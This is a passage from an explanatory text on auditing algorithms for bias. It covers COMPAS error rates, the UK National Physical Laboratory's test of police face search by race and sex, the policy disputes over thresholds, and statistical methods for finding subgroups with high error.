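One partial check is to count only violent crimes, for which researchers believe arrests follow offences more evenly. ProPublica did this with COMPAS's separate score for violence. The false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38 percent and 63 percent respectively. Uneven policing of petty crime is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap. But Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that rates of rearrest for violence also differed, at 21 percent for Black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants, so a single threshold would probably produce unequal error rates here too. Neither side can recalculate its preferred measure for reoffending rather than rearrest, because nobody has a record of who committed the crimes that police never solved.

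## Race, sex and false matches in British police face search

Testers of face-recognition programs can photograph volunteers and know for certain who is in each picture, which avoids the problem with arrest records. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, began the auditing of face software by race and sex together. It found that commercial programs were worst at guessing the sex of darker-skinned women.

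Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between demographic groups persist in its latest results, although the leading programs have changed. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, repeats a figure from the Federation of American Scientists in its blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2026): the best system of March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. But a ratio can be huge when both rates are tiny, so a police force needs the rates themselves to know how often a search will produce the wrong person. A British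 laboratory has published these rates for a program that police use every day.

### The search and the test

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Forces search it by face about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. A program made by Cognitec scores each custody photograph for similarity to the probe image and returns the closest as candidates. If police set a threshold, the program leaves out candidates that score below it. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

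The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report commissioned by the Home Office. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were either police cadets under 18 or people from agencies for actors and extras. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men. The testers added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 for each of the same six groups.

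In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's custody-style photograph. The testers ran another 3,914 searches with that photograph removed, so any candidate returned was wrong. (The second number is larger because the 401 removed photographs could now also serve as probes.) A false negative is a search of the first kind that fails to return the right photograph. A false positive is a search of the second kind that returns any candidate.

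With no threshold, the program ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right one second in two more, and could not process the remaining image. Its accuracy did not differ noticeably between groups. But without a threshold the program always returns candidates, and they are all wrong if the person is not in the database.

### What the threshold does to the gaps

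NPL measured both kinds of error at five thresholds. These are the false positive rates, in percent:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| White | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Black | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
| Asian | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
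| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate of 5.5 percent for Black people is an average of 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men, whose rate is close to that of white men. The high rate for Black women also explains the sex gap at this threshold. Women had a false positive rate of 3.8 percent and men 1.5 percent, but without the Black volunteers the rates would have been about 1.2 percent for women and 1.9 percent for men. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) takes the 2025 test as confirming earlier research that face recognition works better on men. The results at 0.75 and 0.70 support that reading, since women had the higher rate in all three ethnic groups,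 but at 0.80 the disadvantage was almost entirely confined to Black women.

A threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive, but the program then missed more true matches, and it missed them unevenly. These are the false negative rates, also in percent:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White women | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| White men | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Asian women | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
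| Asian men | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Black men | 17.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

Black women fare worst at 0.80 and Black men at 0.90. A missed match is harder to call a disadvantage than a false one, because it benefits an offender but harms his victims. Police also use the search to identify missing or dead people, and a miss helps nobody in those cases.

The size of a gap also depends on whether the auditor measures it as a difference or a ratio. For Black and white women, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate for both groups, but the two measures of the gap move in opposite directions. The difference falls from 57 percentage points at a threshold of 0.70 to 35 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.80, while the ratio rises from about 5 to 12 and then to nearly 100.

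Some of these gaps arise because the same score does not mean the same thing for every group. For Asian men at a threshold of 0.90, the program missed 1.0 percent of true matches and made no false positives. For white men at 0.80, it missed 1.2 percent and made almost none. The program tells Asian men apart at least as well as it does white men, but it gives them higher scores, so a common threshold of 0.80 is looser for them.

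The results for Black women are less clear. At a threshold of 0.80, they had 9.9 percent false positives and 0.6 percent missed matches, which is no worse than the results for white women at 0.70 (14.9 and 0.5 percent). This again suggests that the program gives Black women higher scores, not that it is worse at telling their faces apart. But a threshold of 0.85 eliminated false positives for white women while missing 3.2 percent of true matches. Black women needed a higher threshold, and by 0.90 the program was missing 9.9 percent of their true matches. Separate thresholds might close some of the gaps, but an operator would have to guess an unknown person's race and sex, often from a poor picture, before choosing one.

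### How certain the gaps are

NPL published a standard error for each rate at 0.80. The standard error indicates how far an estimate from a sample of this size typically falls from the true value. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a gap extends about two standard errors either side of it.

| Gap in false positive rate at 0.80 | Points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black minus white | 5.5 | 2.5 to 8.4 |
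| Asian minus white | 4.0 | 1.8 to 6.1 |
| Black minus Asian | 1.5 | −2.1 to 5.1 |
| Black women minus Black men | 9.5 | 4.4 to 14.6 |
| Asian men minus Asian women | 2.3 | −2.4 to 7.0 |
| All women minus all men | 2.3 | 0.3 to 4.3 |

The gaps between white volunteers and Black or Asian volunteers are very unlikely to be due to chance, as is the gap between Black women and Black men. The test cannot establish whether Black or Asian people have the higher rate, or whether Asian men fare worse than Asian women. The gap between all women and all men is borderline. NPL did not correct for running several comparisons, and this gap would not be statistically significant after a strict correction. The risk of mistaking chance for a real gap grows quickly when auditors compare many subgroups.

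The intervals are wide because the test contains many photographs but few people. Volunteers supplied nearly ten photographs each on average, so the 60 Black women account for roughly 590 searches. If those searches were independent, the standard error on their 9.9 percent would be about 1.2 points, but NPL gives 2.6. This is probably because searches using photographs of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so a few women whose faces resemble many others can account for a large share of the errors. The 590 searches provide about as much information as 130 searches for 130 different women.

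The white rate is even more fragile. Its standard error, 0.04 points, is as large as the rate itself, as happens when one person accounts for all the errors in a group. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The ratio is correct, but one more white woman with a similar share of false matches would have cut it roughly in half, while hardly changing the difference of about 10 points.

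At a threshold of 0.85, Black women still had the highest false positive rate, 1.2 percent, or about seven searches, but NPL judged the variation between groups too small to assess as statistically significant. If errors cluster within individuals as much as they do at 0.80, the interval for Black women would run from about −0.7 to 3.1 percent. A rate can't be negative, but the formula is rough this close to zero. An auditor who mistakenly treated every photograph as independent would get an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 percent and conclude that the gap was real. With the same rate and clustering, a test would need about 150 Black women for the interval just to exclude zero, and about 300 for a good chance of detecting the gap.

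This matters because NPL counts a system as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance condition is easier to meet with a smaller test. NPL knew that a smaller cohort would have revealed less, but it set no limit on how large a gap could go undetected. Anterior's auditors avoided this weakness by deciding in advance how large a difference they would tolerate.

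Age could account for part of the Black women's higher false positive rate if they were younger than the other volunteers. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 5.2 percent for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and only 0.1 percent for those over 41, but NPL does not break down race and sex by age. Age is unlikely to account for most of the difference, because the white volunteers had almost no false positives at any age.

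### Who bears a false match

When COMPAS wrongly flags a defendant, that defendant suffers for the mistake. A false match in a face search instead harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the probe image and who may become a suspect. The person in the probe image loses nothing and, if guilty, may benefit. NPL groups its false positive rates by the demographic group of the person police are looking for, rather than that of the person wrongly matched. The two people usually belong to the same group, but not always.

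The laboratory therefore also counted the wrong candidates. The next table shows the makeup of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70, first with equal numbers of probes from each group and then with probes weighted to match the census or police arrests.

| People searched for | Searches returning anyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
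| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers | 34% | 37% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| As in the census | 15% | 15% | 5% | 17% | 15% | 33% | 16% |
| As in arrests | 13% | 9% | 16% | 4% | 27% | 14% | 29% |

Black women make up 37 percent of the wrong candidates when each group has the same number of probes, but 9 percent when probes are in proportion to arrests, because police would rarely be searching for a Black woman. White men's share rises from 4 percent to 29 percent. NPL concludes from results like these that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

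The conclusion is right about the totals, but the program is still biased. Black women account for about 1 percent of the arrests NPL used and 9 percent of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the wrong candidates. The mix of probes also matters. The more often police search for suspects from one group, the more often innocent members of that group turn up as candidates, even if the program treats every face alike. Without a threshold, where the program's bias has much less effect, Black men make up 5 percent of top-ranked wrong candidates if the mix of probes matches the census and 10 percent if it matches arrests.

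Adding a threshold protects everyone from false matches, but it protects white men more than Black women. With equal numbers of probes and no threshold, 100 searches for people who are not in the database would put about 20 Black women and 13 white men at the top of the list. With a threshold of 0.70, those numbers would fall to about 13 Black women and one white man.

The rates in actual police work could differ considerably. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. It is also much less balanced. If its photographs follow the pattern of arrests, it contains about six times as many Black women as the test database did and more than 400 times as many white men. False positives would then be more common for both groups, but they could increase more for white men, making the gap narrower than in the test. The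 volunteers' probe photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills, and NPL warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit their images.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

Home Office minister Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that NPL shared its first findings with the department in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which it said greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they had fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

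The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not measure how much useful information police lost. If NPL's rates held in practice and the higher threshold was 0.90, the program would find 92 percent of true matches and return no false ones. A yield of 14 percent would then mean that only about 15 percent of searches were for someone in the database. In that case, about three-quarters of the potential matches at the old threshold were false, and removing them was an improvement. But if real probe images are much worse than the volunteers' photographs, true matches also score lower, and the higher threshold may have discarded many of them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of which candidates proved to be right.

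Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The forces argue that a match is a lead, which takes little effort to check and might identify a dangerous offender, but their argument depends on the checks working.

The Home Office and the police council refused to say what threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the program returned the true match in over 99 percent of searches where one existed. In NPL's results, that figure is 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.80, so the setting was probably no stricter than about 0.80, where the gaps by race were unmistakable. The Home Office says the same results show that the program is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a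 limited set of circumstances".

### The regulator, the inspectors and the replacement

The Home Office published the test in December 2025, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, responded the next day. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The ICO later audited several forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that they complied less well when searching stored images than when using live face recognition, which scans passers-by. The ICO told them to check that their systems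 were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

The government's main defence has been that people check every match. NPL did not test those checks, which are difficult because the wrong candidates an operator sees are the faces most like the probe image out of 19 million. Police documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knew how many people officers had wrongly questioned. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man two months later, but one arrest is not enough to show whether mistakes affect one group more than others.

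The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the bias had affected people, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases heavy reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the program was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which puts people who should not be in the database at risk of a false match.

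According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 percent returned at least one possible match, compared with 14 percent under the stricter threshold of 2024. Changes in the images police upload could explain part of the difference, but the 74 percent rate is what one would expect from a permissive setting.

Police are due to get a new program from IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test states that the program has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, describes the program as "without bias", which does not follow from the test result. NPL tested both programs with a similar dataset and method, so the new test could probably also have missed a gap of about one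 percentage point in a subgroup as small as the Black women. The result also applies only to particular settings, which the department says police can consider changing nationally as a matter of operational policy. A lower threshold could bring back disparities, as it did in 2024.

When Wilding and Boffey wrote, the Home Office expected the replacement to be operational in 2026. It now says forces can roll it out from 2027. The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against forces that break the rules. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable. As of mid-November 2026, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

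## Searching census income data for subgroups with high error

The National Physical Laboratory chose its six groups before running any searches. Most auditors also choose groups in advance, starting with race, sex and perhaps their combinations, so they can miss failures in a group nobody thought to check, such as self-employed women over 60. Several programs now search for such subgroups automatically. Researchers call any describable part of the data a slice, whether or not it is demographic. Finding slices with high error has proved much easier than showing that the error is real.

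Researchers usually test these programs on census tables, where a classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Tables suit the task because their columns already describe the people in them, while images such as chest X-rays come without such descriptions.

### Adult and its successor

The usual test bed is UCI Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people with 14 attributes each, including age, education, occupation, race and sex. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use it. They traced it to the 1994 US Current Population Survey and rebuilt it from the original records. The dataset gives an income for everyone, so selective labels are not a problem.

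The reconstruction also exposed a problem with the $50,000 threshold, which was a high income in 1994. About 24 percent of people earned more than that, but only 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women did. A program that answered "no" for everybody would therefore be right about 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women. A standard model trained on Adult is 85 percent accurate overall, 91.4 percent for Black people and 92.7 percent for women. Its higher accuracy for the two groups is misleading, because it beats always answering "no" by less than 4 points for each of them, compared with about 9 points overall.

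Ding and colleagues then moved the income cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. This changed both the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost in closing them. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A fairness result on Adult may therefore depend on the arbitrary cut-off chosen when preparing the data.

Their replacement, Folktables, draws on the much larger American Community Survey. Its five tasks are to predict a person's income, employment, public health insurance, change of address and length of commute. The income task has data on 1,664,500 people for 2018. Researchers can also compare states and years. Ding and colleagues found that gaps between groups varied greatly by state and that more data did not necessarily shrink them. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Folktables tasks as its benchmark.

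### Gaps that cancel out

Checking one attribute at a time can miss even an extreme disparity. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, in which half of every group has a positive label. A classifier flags all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. Its false positive rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
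| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Auditing by race alone or by sex alone finds no gap. This is called fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result, although it can happen unintentionally. A milder version, with rates of 30 and 10 percent instead of 100 and 0, would be harder to notice. The rate for each race and each sex would then be 20 percent.

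The obvious remedy is to check every combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups if a description may use any number of them. Nor can an auditor demand equal error rates for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier fails completely on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that some simple rule on the protected attributes can describe. They call a classifier fair to within a tolerance γ if every such group g satisfies

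P(in g and truly negative) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ,

where FPR is the overall false positive rate. In the example, the product for Black men is 1/8 × 0.5, or 0.0625. Multiplying by the group's size keeps an audit from chasing noise in tiny groups, but it also leaves those groups unprotected. If γ is 0.01 and a group's truly negative members make up 1 percent of the population, the standard allows a gap of any size.

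How hard is it to find a group that breaks the condition? Kearns and colleagues proved that the task is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, weak agnostic learning. That problem asks for a rule that predicts yes-or-no answers better than chance, whenever some rule of the permitted kind can do so. To turn an audit into a learning problem, take only the truly negative people and try to predict from their protected attributes whether the classifier flagged them. In the example, the rule "flagged if a Black man, otherwise not" is right 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. A rule that beats guessing must pick out people whom the classifier flags unusually often or unusually seldom, so it leads the auditor to a group with a gap. Conversely, any group with a large gap supplies such a rule. (The exact theorem covers classifiers that flag half of the people in question.)

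Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient program can solve this learning problem in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes, so no efficient audit is guaranteed to find every unfair subgroup. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for such subgroups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups the regression could find.

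### SliceFinder and SliceLine

Engineers approached the search from another direction, as a way of debugging models. SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced, looks for slices that are large, easy to describe and worse than the rest of the data. It measures error by log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true answer. Giving everyone a probability of 0.5 yields a log loss of 0.69. On Adult, their classifier produced these results:

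| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size is the difference in average loss between a slice and everyone else, divided by the typical spread of individual losses. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. SliceFinder reports a slice only if its effect size reaches a user-set threshold and Welch's t-test indicates that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

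The program first tests slices with one condition, such as "men". It then adds a second condition to those that did not qualify, then a third. It does not subdivide slices that qualify, so if "men" qualifies, it never tests men with doctorates. A faster version grows a decision tree, which splits the data on one attribute at a time but produces only slices that do not overlap.

The subgroups with the highest error on the Adult dataset are men and people with advanced degrees, who are not the usual victims of discrimination. Their error is probably higher because more of them earn near $50,000, which makes it harder to predict whether they earn more than that. A search for high error therefore finds groups that are hard to predict as well as faults in the model.

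When base rates differ, a gap in accuracy does not imply a violation of equalized odds, although Chung and colleagues suggest it does. Suppose a classifier has a false negative rate of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent for both sexes, and that 11 percent of women and 30 percent of men earn over $50,000. It meets equalized odds, yet it is 91 percent accurate for women and 84.5 percent for men. Equal accuracy can also hide a violation. In the gerrymandering example, the classifier is right about exactly half of each of the four groups, so a search on accuracy would find nothing. An auditor looking for unequal false positives has to search only among people who are truly negative. SliceFinder's step-by-step search would then reach "Black men", because neither "Black" nor "men" qualifies on its own. A decision tree might not, since splitting by race or by sex alone appears to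 gain nothing.

SliceLine, from Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaces SliceFinder's two tests with a single score. For a slice S in a dataset of n people, the score is

α × (average error in S ÷ average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (n ÷ size of S − 1).

The first term rewards high error and the second penalises small size. The user sets the weight α between 0 and 1, and the program returns the slices with the highest positive scores. It can search exhaustively because a slice never has more people or more total error than any broader slice that contains it. This caps the score of every narrower slice, so the program can discard groups of them without evaluating them on the data. On Adult it never took more than 68 seconds. A later version by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, reuses earlier results and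 can run up to ten times faster when the data change slightly.

The choice of α matters a great deal for small groups. Setting the score to zero shows how many times the average error a slice must have before SliceLine will report it:

| Size of slice | α = 0.6 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the data | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| A tenth | 7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A hundredth | 67 | 12 | 6.2 |

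If a classifier is wrong about 15 percent of people, a group for which it is always wrong has only 6.7 times the average error. With α at 0.6, SliceLine would therefore not report such a group if it made up a tenth of the population. Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly used 0.95 in their experiments, but the Python package documented in SliceLine's *Slicefinder* defaults to 0.6.

### FairTree

Both programs need categories, so the user has to cut a continuous variable such as age into bands. A badly placed cut can put people the model classifies accurately in the same band as people it often misclassifies. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids these cuts by adapting a method that test designers developed to detect unfair exam questions (differential item functioning).

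FairTree starts from each person's residual, the prediction minus the true value. To check age, it lines people up from youngest to oldest and adds up the residuals one by one, after subtracting the overall average from each. If the model errs in the same way at every age, the running total wanders around zero. If it overestimates the young, the total climbs through the young people and falls back afterwards, with its peak at the age where the behaviour changes. In symbols, the total after the first k of n people is

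W(k) = (sum of the first k centred residuals) ÷ (σ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. When nothing is wrong, the largest value of |W| exceeds 1.358 only 5 percent of the time in large samples. Suppose predictions for the youngest 200 of 1,000 people run 0.2 higher, relative to the truth, than predictions for the rest, and σ is 0.5. After 200 people the total is 200 × 0.16 = 32, and dividing by 0.5 × √1,000 gives about 2.0, so FairTree reports a break there.

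It then splits the data at the break and repeats the test on each side. A second pass, on squared residuals, looks for groups whose predictions are more erratic but not too high or too low on average. Debelak calls the first problem bias and the second variance, and suggests that groups with high variance often need more or better data. But for a yes-or-no outcome, residuals also vary more wherever the outcome is harder to predict, as it seems to be for people with doctorates in Adult, and more data may not change that.

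Debelak compared this method with SliceLine in simulations based on automated essay grading. Each simulated dataset had five yes-or-no attributes, and in some, the grades of one half of the writers were shifted. The table gives the share of datasets in which each program flagged anything. FairTree's permutation version tests significance by reshuffling the data instead of using the formula.

| Essays | True shift in grade | FairTree | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
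| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | none | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 75% | 18% | 97% |
| 500 | none | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 1,000 | none | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With only 100 essays, SliceLine reported a problem in almost every simulation, whether or not there was one. Sagadeeva and Boehm had argued that false discoveries were unlikely because users require large slices and inspect the results. The simulations support this claim for 1,000 essays but not for 100. The comparison was somewhat harsh on SliceLine because Debelak allowed slices of as few as 10 essays, while its designers recommend at least 32.

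At the package's default α of 0.6, SliceLine found nothing in any simulation. Under its scoring formula, a subgroup containing half the data must have 1.7 times the average error to qualify, and even the largest shift raised that subgroup's error to only about 1.2 times the average. A larger sample would not have helped, because the formula does not account for statistical certainty.

FairTree was weaker when two attributes were correlated. In one simulation, an essay's topic affected its grade and the writer's sex did not, but boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem but identified the right cause only 66 percent of the time. It would also miss the gerrymandering example, because the average residual there is zero for each race and each sex, so the program would not make a first split.

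On the Adult dataset, Debelak planted two faults in the predictions of a classifier that was 85.5 percent accurate. He raised the predictions for everyone under 25 by 0.35 and added random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both faults and did not flag a shuffled variable. It also found that the model behaved differently by level of education, which Debelak had not planted but which fits SliceFinder's results. When Debelak grouped ages and hours into bands of ten, FairTree placed the age break at 35 instead of 25. On the same banded data, SliceLine missed both faults and returned only the slice "men". Men do have higher error, as Chung and colleagues had found, but this is unrelated to the planted faults.

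### Searching through questions to the model

These programs need a table of predictions and true answers, which a company may refuse to hand over. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* considers an auditor who can only submit cases and see the model's decisions. The auditor learns a "bias probe", a function that describes how decisions differ between groups, and chooses each new case based on what it would reveal about that difference. The probe also indicates where in the data the disparities are largest.

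In the worst case, halving the margin of error roughly doubles the number of cases needed, whereas random sampling would roughly quadruple it. The auditor does not have to reconstruct the model, which protects the company's secrets. A variant still works if the company falsifies some of its answers to hide a disparity, as long as it falsifies fewer than half. The auditor uses the probes to compare selection rates rather than errors.

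### Repairing a score one subgroup at a time

A developer can use subgroup search to correct a model as well as to audit it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, extends calibration from a few groups to a large collection of overlapping ones. A score f is multicalibrated to within a tolerance ε if

|P(Y = 1 | f = v, in g) − v| ≤ ε

for every group g in the collection and every score v, leaving aside combinations too rare to measure. The algorithm works as follows:

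1. Give everyone a starting score, such as 0.5.
2. Search for a group and a score at which the actual rate of positive outcomes differs from the score by more than ε.
3. Move the scores of those people to the actual rate.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Suppose self-employed women with a score of 0.4 make up 2 percent of the data, and only 25 percent of them earn over $50,000. The algorithm lowers their score to 0.25. Some of these women are also graduates or over 60, so the change may worsen calibration for those groups, and the algorithm has to search again.

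The algorithm must eventually stop, because each correction makes the score more accurate. The average squared error falls by the share of people corrected times the square of the change, which in this example is 0.02 × 0.15², or 0.00045. If everyone starts at 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25, and it cannot drop below zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 and each correction covering at least 1 percent of the data, the algorithm must stop within 10,000 rounds. The search is the difficult step, and it is the same learning problem that Kearns and colleagues identified in auditing.

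Checking for multicalibration would reveal the problem with the bank that scored applicants by postcode alone, because applicants with good credit histories would default less often than their scores implied. The check works only if the groups it covers include some defined by credit history, so someone must have recorded that history. Multicalibration also does not resolve the conflict between calibration and equalized odds.

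### False alarms from searching

All these searches can produce false alarms. If a classifier is equally accurate for everyone and an auditor tests 1,000 slices at the usual 5 percent level, about 50 will appear significantly worse than average by chance. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the slices overlap, the expected number among 1,000 is still about 50, but the false alarms tend to come in clusters of similar groups and can seem to confirm one another.

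The search also exaggerates the size of the problem. If all 1,000 slices are independent, contain 200 people each and have a true error rate of 15 percent, the observed rates will mostly fall between 10 and 20 percent, but the highest will be around 24 percent. An auditor who reports only the worst slice would report a gap of 9 points where none exists. When real gaps exist, the largest observed gap still tends to be an overestimate, because a slice is more likely to rank highest if chance has raised its observed error rate.

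The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices of 200 people, a slice's error rate must exceed the average by about 10 percentage points to be flagged, compared with 4 points without the correction. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but the audit would miss a real gap of 10 points about half the time.

The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices an auditor reports, instead of trying to avoid any. The auditor ranks the slices by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 slices have a p-value of 0.005 or less. Chance alone would produce about five such slices, so about a tenth of the 50 are probably false alarms. An auditor who can accept one false alarm in ten may report all 50.

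SliceFinder cannot easily use this procedure because the number of slices it will test isn't known in advance. It uses alpha-investing instead, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Chung and colleagues risked the whole budget on each test because they expected the largest slices, which are tested first, to be the most likely to have truly high error. If several early tests failed, little of the budget would be left for the small slices tested last.

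The auditor can also split the data, searching one half for suspicious slices and testing only those on the other half. In the example with no real gaps, the slice that showed 24 percent error in the first half would average 15 percent in the second. However, halving the data widens every confidence interval by about 40 percent.

### Guarantees for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer two guarantees, one for clearing groups and one for flagging them. They consider wrongly clearing a group the worse mistake, so clearing requires the stronger guarantee, which is 95 percent confidence that the stated limits hold for every group simultaneously. The auditor can then pick out any group after seeing the results without invalidating its interval.

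The margins come from bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the audit data with replacement. For each new sample, a program recalculates the gap for every group and records the largest departure from the original figures, after adjusting for group size. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how large the worst chance departure is likely to be. Because the gaps for overlapping groups vary together across samples, the method can give tighter margins than Bonferroni's, which ignores the overlap. Without the adjustment for size, the margins for all but the largest groups were too wide to be useful.

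Cherian and Candès flag groups by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the gaps. They tested this on the Folktables income data for California, where they could check each flag against a much larger set of people. They allowed 10 percent of flags to be false, and the actual share was well below that at every sample size.

They also returned to the COMPAS data and searched combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 points above average. Nearly every group of defendants under 25 met this threshold, and among Black defendants the method traced the disparity to the younger ones. ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not show this. They also searched using Northpointe's preferred measure, the share of people scored as high risk who reoffend. This search identified women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as groups for whom a high score was less reliable,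 which fits the earlier finding that COMPAS overstated women's risk.

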